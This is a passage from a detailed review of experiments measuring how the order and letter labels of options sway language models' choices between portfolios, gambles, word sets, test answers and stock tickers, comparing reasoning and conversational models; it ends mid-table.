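| Tradeoff | 12% return, 20% deviation | 5% return, 10% deviation | 0.80 | 80% | 55% |
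| Iso-utility | 14% return, 40% deviation | 10% return, 30% deviation | 0.02 | 65% | 36% |

Only the last pair counts as decided by position, because X's share of choices drops below one half when X comes second. In the tradeoff pair, X narrowly keeps its lead, but it would have lost it if the difference in return had been slightly smaller.

The table also shows a limit of the position-determined rate, which registers only the letter with the higher score. The dominance pair adds nothing to the count, yet a user who draws one reply at a temperature of 1 would get the better portfolio 87 percent of the time in one order and 66 percent in the other. Llama 3.1 8B does worse and, by the same calculation, would pick the inferior portfolio 38 percent of the time when the better one comes first and 46 percent when it comes second. These figures are approximate because the estimation sample left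 out this type of pair. Still, "zero of 1,260" means only that the better portfolio always had the higher score, not that the model would always choose it.

Averaging the signal over models hides equally large differences. On the same dominance pair, the average preference is 6.1 log-odds, but the estimates imply about 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.6 for Gemma 4.

Outside finance, too, order changes fewer choices when the model is more certain. *Consider, Then Choose* had models choose among 20 answers, once in the original order and once in a shuffled one, and measured how sure each model was by asking about each answer separately. When the model's leading answer had a probability below 0.8, shuffling changed more than a third of the choices. Between 0.9 and 0.999 it changed about 17 percent, and at 0.999 and above it still changed 7 percent. That 7 percent is higher than any rate on the dominance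 menus, perhaps because 20 answers can be reordered in many more ways than two options can.

Buchanan and Foster report no rates by menu type for the closed models. They report that all five models passed the dominance test perfectly, but the test uses the corrected log-odds, from which the mirror has already removed the premium. A model with a preference of 1 and a premium of 3 for the first slot would pass even though it would pick the first slot in both orders, including when that slot holds the worse portfolio. The placebo scores can't replace the missing rates either. Gemma 4 had the most extreme placebo score of the open-weight models and the lowest rate on tradeoff menus, while Llama 3.1 8B had the best placebo score and a tradeoff rate close to the average.

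Buchanan and Foster also tested whether adding a third portfolio, worse than both others, changes the odds between the original two. They write that a model's susceptibility to this effect varies strongly with its placebo index, and suggest that sensitivity to position explains both. Across their twelve models, though, the two scores have a correlation of only about 0.24. Gemma 2 splits almost evenly on placebo menus but reacts strongly to the third portfolio, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does the reverse.

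### What first place is worth

The next table uses the paper's estimates to convert the position premium into percentage points of yearly return for all seven open-weight models. The conversion holds the second moment fixed, which is the squared standard deviation plus the squared return.

| Model | Premium, main sample (log-odds) | In points of return | Premium, random pairs (log-odds) | In points of return |
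|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 4.5 | 0.12 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 3.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 3.6 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.9 | 0.81 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.38 | 2.2 | 1.63 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.97 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | −0.4 | −0.73 | −0.4 |

A premium of three or four points is large on a grid where returns run from 2 to 18 percent. When two portfolios differ in value by fewer points of return than the premium, position decides the choice, and the model picks the same slot in both orders. Gemma 4's premium is only 0.4 points, and its tradeoff rate is by far the lowest.

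The effect of position can also be measured in risk. Suppose two portfolios have the same return and the one listed second has a standard deviation of 30 percent. Llama 3.1 70B would choose the one listed first half the time even if its standard deviation were about 41 percent. The corresponding figure is 40 percent for Qwen 3 14B and 37 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Being listed first makes up for a smaller loss of return with Qwen 3 14B than with Llama 3.1 8B, but for a larger increase in risk, because Qwen 3 14B needs so little extra return to accept more risk.

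The 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B are the least reliable of these figures, because Buchanan and Foster kept only 200 of that model's 680 main pairs after filtering out unusable answers. They kept all 680 random pairs, and on those the value of first place falls to 2.9 points, about the same as for Ministral and Llama 3.1 70B.

Qwen 3 8B's premium changes sign between the two samples, and chance in drawing the random pairs does not explain the change. The premium stayed between −1.06 and −0.92 in all ten random samples that Buchanan and Foster drew. The two samples contain different kinds of pairs, because the algorithm behind the main sample tends to select pairs that lie far apart in return and risk. A small average premium can therefore result from larger premiums of opposite sign that partly cancel out. This is probably why Qwen 3 8B has the highest position-determined rate on tradeoff menus,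 20 percent, even though its average premium is worth only one point of return.

The other models' premiums also vary, mostly without changing sign. Buchanan and Foster sorted the random pairs into three groups by how difficult the choice should be for the model and compared the average premium in each. The groups differed by only 0.07 log-odds for Llama 3.1 70B but by 0.90 for Gemma 2, which is more than Gemma 2's average premium. Difficulty and location on the grid together accounted for 16 to 31 percent of the variation between pairs, depending on the model. They therefore advise reading the premium as an average over a particular set of menus.

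### How a fixed order distorts estimated risk aversion

An experimenter who always lists the safer portfolio first will mistake a preference for first place for a preference for safety. Buchanan and Foster describe a portfolio's value to the model as

value = return − β × second moment

where β measures aversion to risk. A model without a position premium accepts a riskier portfolio when the extra return exceeds β times the difference in second moments, Δ. With a premium of b log-odds and a sensitivity to return of κ, the extra return at which the model is indifferent becomes

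safer portfolio first: β × Δ + b/κ

riskier portfolio first: β × Δ − b/κ

The last term is the premium from the previous table, in points of return. A difference in second moments of 1,200 is roughly the step from a standard deviation of 20 percent to one of 40 percent. For that difference, the paper's estimates for the main sample imply the following required extra returns, in percentage points per year.

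| Model | Both orders | Safer portfolio always first | Riskier portfolio always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4.0 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.4 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9 | 15.4 | 6.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 13.6 | 17.6 | 9.7 |

Llama 3.1 70B's measured caution differs by a factor of more than four between the two fixed orders, a larger gap than the one between the most and least cautious models in the "both orders" column. Order also changes how it compares with other models. With both orders, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 4 are about equally cautious, but Llama looks nearly twice as cautious as Gemma with the safer portfolio first and less than half as cautious with the riskier one first. Collecting more replies in a single order would make the estimate more precise but would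 not correct this error.

A regression can correct for some of the position effect without showing each pair in both orders. It can include a constant for the first option's advantage, which the constant can absorb because that advantage doesn't grow with the difference between the portfolios. This works only if the advantage is the same for every pair, which the results for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B rule out. Buchanan and Foster rely on such a constant for the closed models, but they also show every pair in both orders, so an uneven advantage should distort β only to a limited extent.

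If position decides nearly every choice, the choices can't be used to estimate what a model values. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses choices between travel options to infer how much extra a model will pay for features of a room. For the smaller models, the order bias was so strong that the experimenters could not fit a choice model. A model that always answers "A" gives the same reply at any price, so its answers don't show how much it would pay for a view. Three other models also showed order bias, but their results were similar when the experimenters swapped the contents of A and B and estimated everything again.

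Mirroring, or presenting the options in both orders, removes the effect of order but leaves other distortions in place. Buchanan and Foster mirrored both a conversational prompt and a compact one. Switching from the conversational prompt to the compact one reduced the extra return needed for Llama 3.1 8B to accept the same increase in risk from 10.9 points to 0.2. For Ministral it fell from 13.6 to 5.2, while for Llama 3.1 70B it barely changed, from 5.8 to 6.0. For some small models, then, the wording of the question matters even more than the order of the options, and a mirrored estimate applies only to the prompt used.

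### Comparable results from other experiments

Few other lottery experiments use enough different pairs to give a comparable rate. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) presents its gambles in both orders but builds them all from three base pairs, while each figure in the portfolio table is based on 180 pairs.

The order test by Mikaelson and colleagues can be put on a similar scale because its sure amounts rise in steps of one unit. The shift of 0.95 units for Claude Opus 5 means that swapping the options changed its usual choice on about one of the eleven pairs, or 9 percent. Swapping changed none of the other three frontier models' usual choices. As with the portfolios, this rate depends on which options are offered. If the sure amounts had run only from 8 to 12, one changed pair would have been 20 percent of the total.

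At least two of these steady models do not seem to use position even when the expected values are equal. In a separate experiment with the same kind of gamble, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had a certainty equivalent of 9.5 units when they played for themselves. They switched between 9 and 10, so they took a sure 10 over a gamble with an expected value of 10. Mikaelson and colleagues randomised the order in most of their tasks, so a model that chose by position when the expected values were equal would have given mixed answers. These two apparently take the sure sum in either order.

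Buecheler and colleagues found that their shopping agent picked the first of two products in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials. Because the orders were balanced, moving a product from second to first place raised its chance of being chosen by 12.6 percentage points on average. When the selling line had little effect, the first product's share was about 65 percent and the gain about 30 points. The gain again grows as the options become more similar, but it is an average change in probability, whereas the portfolio rates count complete reversals.

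The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less affected by option order. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which asks models to choose between pairs of outcomes in both orders, reports that order effects become rare as models grow, because larger models settle more firmly on one outcome. The portfolio results agree only in part. Qwen 3 14B has lower rates than Qwen 3 8B on both tradeoff and iso-utility menus, but Llama 3.1 70B has about the same rate as Llama 3.1 8B on tradeoff menus and a much higher rate on iso-utility menus (58.9 versus 37.8 percent).

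Mikaelson and colleagues tested frontier models that are newer as well as larger, and ran them with each provider's default reasoning setting, whereas Buchanan and Foster read the choice from a single letter. GPT-5.6 Sol and the others might therefore have been steadier because they worked out the expected value before answering. However, when Buchanan and Foster asked four of their small models to explain their reasoning first, the position premium did not disappear.

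## Do models that reason before answering still follow the order?

The evidence is mixed. In a comparison of 20 models, those trained to reason before answering made nearly the same choices in either order, while the conversational models often changed theirs. In a separate test, four small conversational models relied more on position when the prompt told them to explain their reasoning before choosing. The two experiments used different models, gambles and ways of prompting the reasoning, so both results can be right.

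### Twenty models and 360 people

The comparison comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, published in July 2026 in the proceedings of a peer-reviewed computational linguistics conference. It covers 20 models, seven of them widely used. Three of the seven are reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. Their conversational counterparts are GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat. The seventh, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, behaved like the conversational models. The other 13 are open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo family, including six versions saved partway through training.

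All the gambles derive from three pairs.

| One option | Expected value | Other option | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33.00 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Each pair also appears as a choice between losses, with the same amounts and probabilities. The prompts show the options in both orders and ask for the letter alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Only 36 of the 324 prompts state the odds. The others list 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from each gamble, so the model has to estimate the odds. A score averaged over all the prompts therefore mostly reflects choices from payoff histories. Ge and colleagues sent each prompt to every model ten times at a temperature of 1.

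The frontier reasoning models scored close to perfect on order consistency, which measures how little a model's choice shares change when the options swap places. The conversational models' choices depended strongly on the order, and also changed when gains became losses or when the prompt asked for an explanation. The reasoning versions of the open-weight models were also generally more consistent.

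Chance explains little of this difference. With ten replies per order, a model that chose either option with equal probability would score about 0.82 instead of 1. But the conversational models answered each prompt fairly consistently, which reduces the effect of chance, and raising the number of replies to 50 hardly changed the overall results.

Ge and colleagues also gave the gambles to 360 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. The participants' choices were fairly steady when the options were reordered, much closer to the reasoning models' than to the conversational models' in their sensitivity to order, but not because the participants calculated expected values. Their choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of a chooser who always takes the higher expected value, while the three frontier reasoning models had correlations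 between 0.86 and 1.

The human score is not quite comparable to a model's, however, because Ge and colleagues treat the participants as a single group. If equal numbers of people lean towards the first option and towards the second, the group's shares stay the same in both orders, even though individuals contradict themselves. Ten replies from one model come from the same weights, so any lean they share shows up in the score.

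### The rule that settles every pair

In all three pairs one option has a higher expected value, although in the first pair the difference is only about 1 percent. A model that always takes that option will choose the same gamble in either order. The frontier reasoning models mostly took it, whereas each frontier conversational model had a correlation below 0.5 with the expected-value rule. The reasoning models may therefore choose consistently here because they apply that rule, and they might not do so when both options have the same expected value.

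To describe the choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's replies:

probability of choosing X = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(X) − u(Y))))

Here u is the subjective value of a gamble, which depends on the payoffs, the probabilities and two fitted parameters. The number β measures decisiveness, or how sharply the choice responds to a difference in value. Ge and colleagues fitted β separately for gains and losses and kept it between 0.01 and 1,000. At 0.01 the curve predicts a 50% chance of choosing either gamble in every pair.

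With stated odds, GPT-4.1 had a decisiveness of 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses, compared with 96 and 0.01 for the human participants. Ge and colleagues describe the model's choices between losses as essentially random, like the participants'. Always choosing the first option could also produce a value near zero, because the fitted curve has no term for position and would treat those choices as random. This explanation fits GPT-4.1, which was among the models that were decisive on single prompts and sensitive to order. But a model that reversed its choice whenever the wording of the instruction changed would produce a similar curve, so the curve alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

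### Does training in mathematics make the difference?

Three of the open-weight models come in both a conversational and a reasoning version of the same size. The table shows the fitted decisiveness for gambles with stated odds, together with the average squared error of the curve's predictions.

| Model | Version | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | conversational | 57 | 0.01 | 0.030 |
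| Qwen 2.5 7B | trained for mathematics | 1,000 | 403 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 3 30B | conversational | 56 | 0.01 | 0.041 |
| Qwen 3 30B | reasoning | 726 | 1,000 | 0.004 |
| Olmo 3 7B | conversational | 215 | 121 | 0.041 |
| Olmo 3 7B | reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The reasoning version is more decisive and more predictable in every pair. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups. Their evidence is limited to three pairs from two developers, and the table measures decisiveness and predictability, which are related to order consistency but not the same.

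Ge and colleagues also tested versions of the Olmo models saved after each stage of training. The later stages, which adjust a model using preferred answers and verified rewards, had no systematic effect. Ge and colleagues therefore suspect the earliest stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. After that stage, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B already followed the fitted curve almost perfectly, with an error of 0.001.

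The conversational version of Olmo 3 7B started from these same weights, and its error was 0.029 after its own supervised fine-tuning. Past training in reasoning was therefore not enough to keep its choices predictable. Plausibly, the model has to reason when it answers, and the later training taught it to skip this step. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the difference comes from the training or from writing out the reasoning, because the reasoning and conversational versions differ in both. Comparing a single model with its reasoning mode switched on and off would keep the weights the same.

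Training for reasoning does not guarantee a steady choice when the model must first work out the odds. When payoff histories replaced the stated odds, the decisiveness of the mathematics version of Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to 0.8 for losses. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B stayed much more decisive, at 1,000 for gains and 466 for losses.

Asking conversational models to explain their choices did not make them choose like reasoning models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the expected-value rule, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. Both requests moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further from the rule. The prompt asks for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model that follows the wording gives its letter first, and the explanation cannot affect the choice. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did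 not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it.

### Four small models that explain first

Buchanan and Foster told four of the small open-weight models from their portfolio experiment to explain their reasoning before giving a final choice, then estimated the position premium again. The last two columns give the value of first place in percentage points of yearly return.

| Model | Premium, letter only (log-odds) | Premium, explanation first (log-odds) | Value of first place, letter only | Value of first place, explanation first |
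|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The log-odds overstate the change, because the models also responded more strongly to the portfolios themselves after explaining. Llama 3.1 8B's sensitivity to return rose almost fivefold, from 0.039 to 0.182, but its log-odds premium for first place rose fifteenfold. First place therefore became more valuable even when measured in points of return, reaching 14.4 points, nearly the whole 16-point range of returns in the experiment.

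Suppose Llama 3.1 8B must choose between a portfolio with a 12 percent return and a 20 percent standard deviation and one with a 5 percent return and a 10 percent standard deviation. By the paper's estimates, if the model answers immediately, it picks the higher-return portfolio 57 percent of the time when that portfolio is listed first and 49 percent when it is listed second. If it explains before answering, the shares are 97 and 15 percent. Explaining first makes the model far more confident and its choice far more dependent on the order.

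If the estimated premium were equally large on dominance menus, Llama 3.1 8B would choose a portfolio with a 5 percent return and a 20 percent deviation over one with a 12 percent return and a 10 percent deviation about 77 percent of the time when the worse one came first. This is an extrapolation, because the sample behind the estimates contains no such pairs. An explanation may well make an obviously better option easier to spot, and Buchanan and Foster do not report how often position decided the choice on each type of menu after an explanation.

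Qwen 3 8B's premium changed sign when the model explained its choices, but this is weak evidence that explaining reverses the bias, because the premium already differed in sign between two sets of menus without any explanation. The size of the premium grew from 1.0 to 1.9 points of return, in line with the other three models.

Explaining also changed the models' apparent attitude to risk. The extra return needed to offset a rise in standard deviation from about 20 to 40 percent fell from roughly 10.9 points to 6.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 13.6 to 7.7 for Ministral. It rose from 9.4 to 11.7 for Gemma 2 and from 3.7 to 4.6 for Qwen 3 8B.

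Once a model has written that it favours option A, the letter "A" is almost certain to follow, so the log-odds at that point reflect the explanation more than the menu. Suppose 60 percent of a model's explanations favour the first option and 40 percent the second, and the log-odds of the matching letter are 10 in either case. The average log-odds for the first option would be 2, although a 60 to 40 split corresponds to log-odds of only 0.4. Dividing by the sensitivity to return corrects for much of this, because a near-certain final letter magnifies the response to return as well. The estimates with explanations also have no standard errors, so their exact sizes are less reliable than the direction they share.

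Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may introduce a new kind of path dependence or may merely justify a choice already determined by position. Path dependence here means that the model reads what it has already written as it writes each new sentence. If an explanation begins with the strengths of the first portfolio, the following sentences tend to build on them.

### Why both results can hold

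Model size can't fully explain why the experiments' results differ. The four models that explained first have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, but the mathematics version of Qwen 2.5 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 have 7 billion each, and both are in the steadier group in Ge and colleagues' comparison.

A better candidate explanation is how the models learned to reason. Training rewards reasoning models for reasoning that leads to correct answers, which gives them practice in checking a first impression. A conversational model told to explain has had less of this practice and may produce a plausible case for whichever option it already favours. The results of both experiments fit this account, but neither tested it directly, because Buchanan and Foster included no reasoning models and Ge and colleagues did not control when the models gave their explanations.

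The gambles also differ. A model that maximized expected value could settle most portfolio tradeoffs too, by always taking the higher return. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models instead demanded extra return for extra risk, and the prompt does not specify how much. A model can mention in its explanation that one portfolio has a higher return and the other a lower risk without deciding which matters more, so the order can still affect its choice. In the lottery experiment, the reasoning models largely avoided this problem because they did not demand extra return for risk. How they would choose between portfolios is an open question.

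The lottery experiment may also understate how much order affects reasoning models, because Ge and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens and left out those without a valid choice. If long reasoning hit the limit, the missing replies probably came more often from hard pairs, where order is most likely to matter.

### Evidence from newer models

Later work shows that order can still affect the choices of models that reason, even when one option is better. *Tampered ML* (2026) asks models to choose between an original design for machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. Models often picked the original in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly, its stated reasons identified the flaw in 92 percent of cases. Yet it also showed one of the most visible order effects, so whether it found the flaw depended partly on the flawed design's position.

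Order also affected the reasoning in that experiment. When the original design came second, several models wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence. A model writes its reasoning after reading the options in a given order, so the reasoning is not an independent check on the order effect.

In a different task, answering questions from a set of documents, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that more reasoning tokens do reduce the influence of a document's position. Rereading two portfolios cannot supply a missing preference in the way that searching the documents again can recover a missed fact.

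*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tests judgment calls, which are closer to choices between gambles, but does not vary option order. It compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from four families on short scenarios, each in a neutral version and one designed to trigger a known human bias. No family's reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the inconsistency in its title and advises against relying on the highest reasoning settings as the only remedy.

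For gambles, the closest test of newer models is still the one by Mikaelson and colleagues, who used the default reasoning settings and found an order effect only in Claude Opus 5. They tested a single gamble, so their results don't show how these models handle a range of close choices.

### The experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would show reasoning models many pairs of options that they find about equally attractive, with each pair in both orders. The right pairs would depend on the model. For a model that follows expected value, the two options would have equal expected values, such as a certain 55 dollars and an even chance of 110 dollars. For a model that dislikes risk, the experimenters would first have to find the return at which it switches from one portfolio to the other, then build pairs with returns above and below it.

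Where the developer allows it, each model should answer with reasoning switched on and off, so that the comparison uses the same weights. Counting final choices over many replies would avoid the problem with log-odds after an explanation. With 180 pairs and ten replies per order, each model would need 3,600 replies per setting, not many more than the 3,240 that Ge and colleagues collected. The average shift in choice shares would then have a standard error of at most 1.7 percentage points.

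If reasoning removes the order effect, each option's share of choices will stay the same in both orders, however close the options are. If reasoning only helps the model find the higher expected value, the effect will return as the expected values converge. A model might also always break ties the same way, such as by taking the sure sum, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash apparently do. Its choices would then be the same in both orders even when the expected values are equal, so the experimenters would have to test it on portfolios, where no sure option is available. They should also report the shift separately for each group of pairs, so that premiums of opposite sign do not cancel.

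## Is it the place in the list or the letter?

The position premium combines the effects of the slot and the letter, because the first option is also option A in nearly all of the menus described so far. The difference matters outside experiments, where a list of funds or products often has no letters and the model answers with a name. A preference for first place would still affect the model's choice from such a list, but a preference for the letter A would not.

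The four-cell design described earlier separates the effects of position and letter by swapping the letters while the options stay in place. After the swap, a model that favours the first slot still chooses the same option, while a model that favours the letter A switches to the other one.

Both an option's position and its label could plausibly affect the choice. The model answers by writing a label, and it may be more inclined to write one letter than another even before it reads the payoffs. Position may matter because the model reads in one direction, so it processes the first option without having seen the second.

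### Letters and symbols in a similarity task

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied the options' labels and positions independently. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as five countries each, and asked whether the second or third set was closer to the first. The task is not an economic choice and has no known correct answer. Because they drew the sets at random, an unbiased model should choose each position and each label about half the time.

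They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at a temperature of zero. Each of 180 triplets of sets appeared in 32 versions, which crossed five features:

- letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *) as labels
- the order of the second and third labels
- the order of the second and third sets
- a question about the "closer" or the "farther" set
- a request for an explanation or for none

GPT-4 gave usable answers to 5,447 of the 5,760 prompts. It chose the first of the two candidate sets 63.21 percent of the time, and it chose B over C 74.27 percent of the time.

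These two percentages come from different groups of prompts, because only half of the prompts used letters. GPT-4 chose the first-listed set 53.55 percent of the time with letters and 73.35 percent of the time with symbols. Between the two symbols, it preferred % to * in only 54.16 percent of cases. If the unusable answers were spread evenly over the versions, we can work out from these shares what happened when the labels changed places and the slots did not. The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, which used single words instead of sets.

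| GPT-4 task | First-listed option chosen when its label is B (or %) | First-listed option chosen when its label is C (or *) |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of five items, letters | 78% | 29% |
| Sets of five items, symbols | 78% | 69% |
| Single words, letters | 81% | 48% |

The two figures in a row would be equal if only the slot mattered, and would add up to 100 if only the label mattered. With letters, the first row is close to a pure label effect, since changing the first set's label from B to C cut its share from 78 to 29 percent. With symbols instead of letters, the bias remained but came mostly from the slot. Brucks and Toubia suggest that GPT-4 relies more on order when the labels give it a weaker cue. They cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found a stronger order bias in GPT models when the options had less common letters, such as N, R and S, instead of A, B and C.

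The second experiment had 64,800 prompts, used only letters as labels, and always asked for the closer word without an explanation. GPT-4 chose the first option 64.29 percent of the time and B 66.72 percent of the time. The comparable first-option figure from the first experiment is the 54 percent for prompts with letters, not the 63 percent, so position had a larger effect in the second experiment. The wording of the question probably explains part of the increase, because in the first experiment GPT-4 chose the first option more often when asked for the closer set (70.36 percent) than when asked for the farther one (56.37 percent).

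Some of the prompts in the second experiment told GPT-4 that the experimenters had randomised the order and labels, and others said that the experimenters had chosen them. GPT-4 chose the first option almost as often with the first statement (63.82 percent of the time) as with the second (65.00 percent). In Meta's Llama 3.1, both statements turned the preference towards the second option.

GPT-4 preferred B whichever question it was asked. It chose B 79.68 percent of the time when asked for the closer set and 68.60 percent when asked for the farther set. Alphabetical distance may add something to this preference, because the first set always had the label A and B is closer to A than C is. If distance were the main cause, though, GPT-4 would have favoured C when asked for the farther set.

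The experiment also cannot show a preference for A, because A was the reference set and the models could not choose it. Columbia Business School's press release about the study, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), nevertheless announces a "Puzzling Bias for 'Option A'" in its headline. It also attributes the 63 and 74 percent to "A.I. systems" in general, although both figures come from GPT-4.

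Other models split their bias between order and labels differently. Llama 3.1 chose B over C 76.70 percent of the time and % over * 76.73 percent, so replacing the letters with symbols did not weaken its preference for one label. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, preferred % to * (77.15 percent) more strongly than B to C (64.10 percent), and chose the first option only 53.16 percent of the time. So at most GPT-4's results support the advice to use unusual labels, and those labels made even GPT-4 more sensitive to order.

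Asking GPT-4 for an explanation reduced both effects. It chose the first option 58.28 percent of the time, down from 67.87 percent, and the option labeled B 69.50 percent of the time, down from 78.76 percent. The same request strengthened GPT-3's preference for the first option, as it did for most of the small models in the portfolio experiment.

Brucks and Toubia recommend taking the majority answer over all 32 versions. Under this rule, GPT-4 chose the second set rather than the third 50.01 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 50.06 percent. An even split is weak evidence of good judgment, and Brucks and Toubia note that a coin flip would also produce one. They therefore compared GPT-4's answers about single words with a separate, rough measure of word similarity, and report that the majority rule also improved accuracy.

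### Test questions with and without letters

Zheng and colleagues (2023) argued, based entirely on test questions, that an option's letter affects a model's choice more than the option's place in the list. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reviews the dispute and reports the main figures as a score for how unevenly a model performs across the answer options, where zero means no difference. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and compared the texts of the answers directly, the score on the MMLU exam fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

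The drop for GPT-3.5 supports the view that the letters matter, since the options still had positions in the list after the letters were removed. Falcon's results support this only in part, because its answers without letters were still more uneven than those of GPT-3.5 with letters. Removing the letters also means that the model no longer has to match an answer to a letter, and that the experimenter compares whole answers instead of single tokens. The drop therefore includes any effect of the new format.

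Models also differ in which letter they choose most often. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly, LLaMA-30B chose A, B, C and D 34.6, 27.3, 22.3 and 15.8 percent of the time. A preference for early positions or for early letters could explain this decline. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the same letters 22.5, 25.6, 32.3 and 19.6 percent of the time. It chose C, the third option, most often, so a simple preference for the first or last position cannot explain its choices.

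Pezeshkpour and Hruschka moved answers between fixed letters, so their results cannot separate the effect of an answer's place in the list from the effect of its letter. They do show that the direction of the combined effect differs between models. On questions with five options, the arrangement that most favored GPT-4's leading answer over its closest rival put the leading answer at A and the rival at E. For InstructGPT, the best arrangement was the reverse.

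Didenko and colleagues conclude that the size of option bias is well established but its direction is disputed. They also cite GPT-4's most extreme result in the similarity task, 91.67 percent, as a preference for a single position. In those prompts, the favoured option was both first and labelled B, so the result cannot be attributed to position alone.

### Gambles and portfolios

*Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*, an undated student poster by Chen, Domingo and Hayes of Binghamton University, reports a small experiment that directly tested whether option letters affect choices between gambles. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o chose between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value, such as a certain loss of 10 dollars or a 10 percent chance of losing 100. The sure amounts ranged from a loss of 10 dollars to a gain of 10, and the odds of the gamble from 5 to 95 percent. This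 gave 380 problems, each put to the models 50 times.

The options were labelled F and J. Each letter was assigned at random to the sure amount or the gamble, and the two were listed in random order, so a preference for a position in the list or an attitude to risk could not produce a consistent preference for one letter. GPT-3.5-turbo still favoured J under all three prompts, which described the gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities, in plain words, or as tickets in a bucket. GPT-4o showed hardly any preference between the letters.

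The poster doesn't state how large the lean was. With 380 problems and 50 replies to each, a prompt produces up to 19,000 answers, so even a lean of one percentage point would stand out from chance. The result shows that a letter can affect choices between gambles, but not that it often decides them. The result is also dated, because both models have long had successors.

Brucks and Toubia suggest that models favour common tokens, such as B over C. A simple version of this idea doesn't explain the lean towards J, because F is more common than J in English text. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for C over A and B on test questions is equally hard to explain by letter frequency. The training data may still influence which labels models favour, but letter frequency alone is a poor guide.

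Buchanan and Foster report that random label tokens made no meaningful difference, which points in the opposite direction. But they report this in a footnote without data, so readers cannot check how many models or menus it covers, or how large a difference would have counted as meaningful.

GPT-4's answers in the similarity task also show that replacing the labels can be a misleading check. The set listed first won 78 percent of the time whether its label was B or %, but most of the effect came from the letter in the first prompt and from the slot in the second. Comparing only these two prompts would therefore hide the effect of the letter. A check on labels has to swap them between the slots as well as replace them.

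The portfolio results provide better evidence against a fixed preference for the letter A. Such a preference would add the same amount to the log-odds of "A" on every menu, but the premium that Buchanan and Foster measured varied with the portfolios. Qwen 3 14B's premium, for example, shrank as the average risk of the two portfolios rose. A fixed preference for the first slot cannot explain this variation either.

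The way Buchanan and Foster measure a model's answer could itself create a small bias towards the letter A. They add up the probabilities of all tokens that match the label, in upper or lower case, so the English word "a" counts as choosing option A. This probably matters little, because the article is unlikely after the words "I choose Option".

### Stock choices without any letters

The clearest evidence that position matters in financial choices comes from an experiment that did not label the options with letters. In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model which of two companies was the better investment, and the model had to answer with the company's ticker, the short code that identifies a stock. A model might prefer a particular company or its ticker, but comparing its answers across the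 two orders separates that preference from the effect of position.

The experiment covered all 306 ordered pairs of 18 large American technology and media companies. Each question named one of ten criteria, such as growth, dividends or risk management, in one of two wordings. The system prompt, an instruction placed before the question, described the model as a conservative, moderate or aggressive adviser, or gave no style. Three repetitions of each combination produced 73,440 answers. The table shows the typical change in a company's probability of being chosen, in percentage points, when it moved from second to first place, for the first wording and no adviser style.

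| Criterion | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
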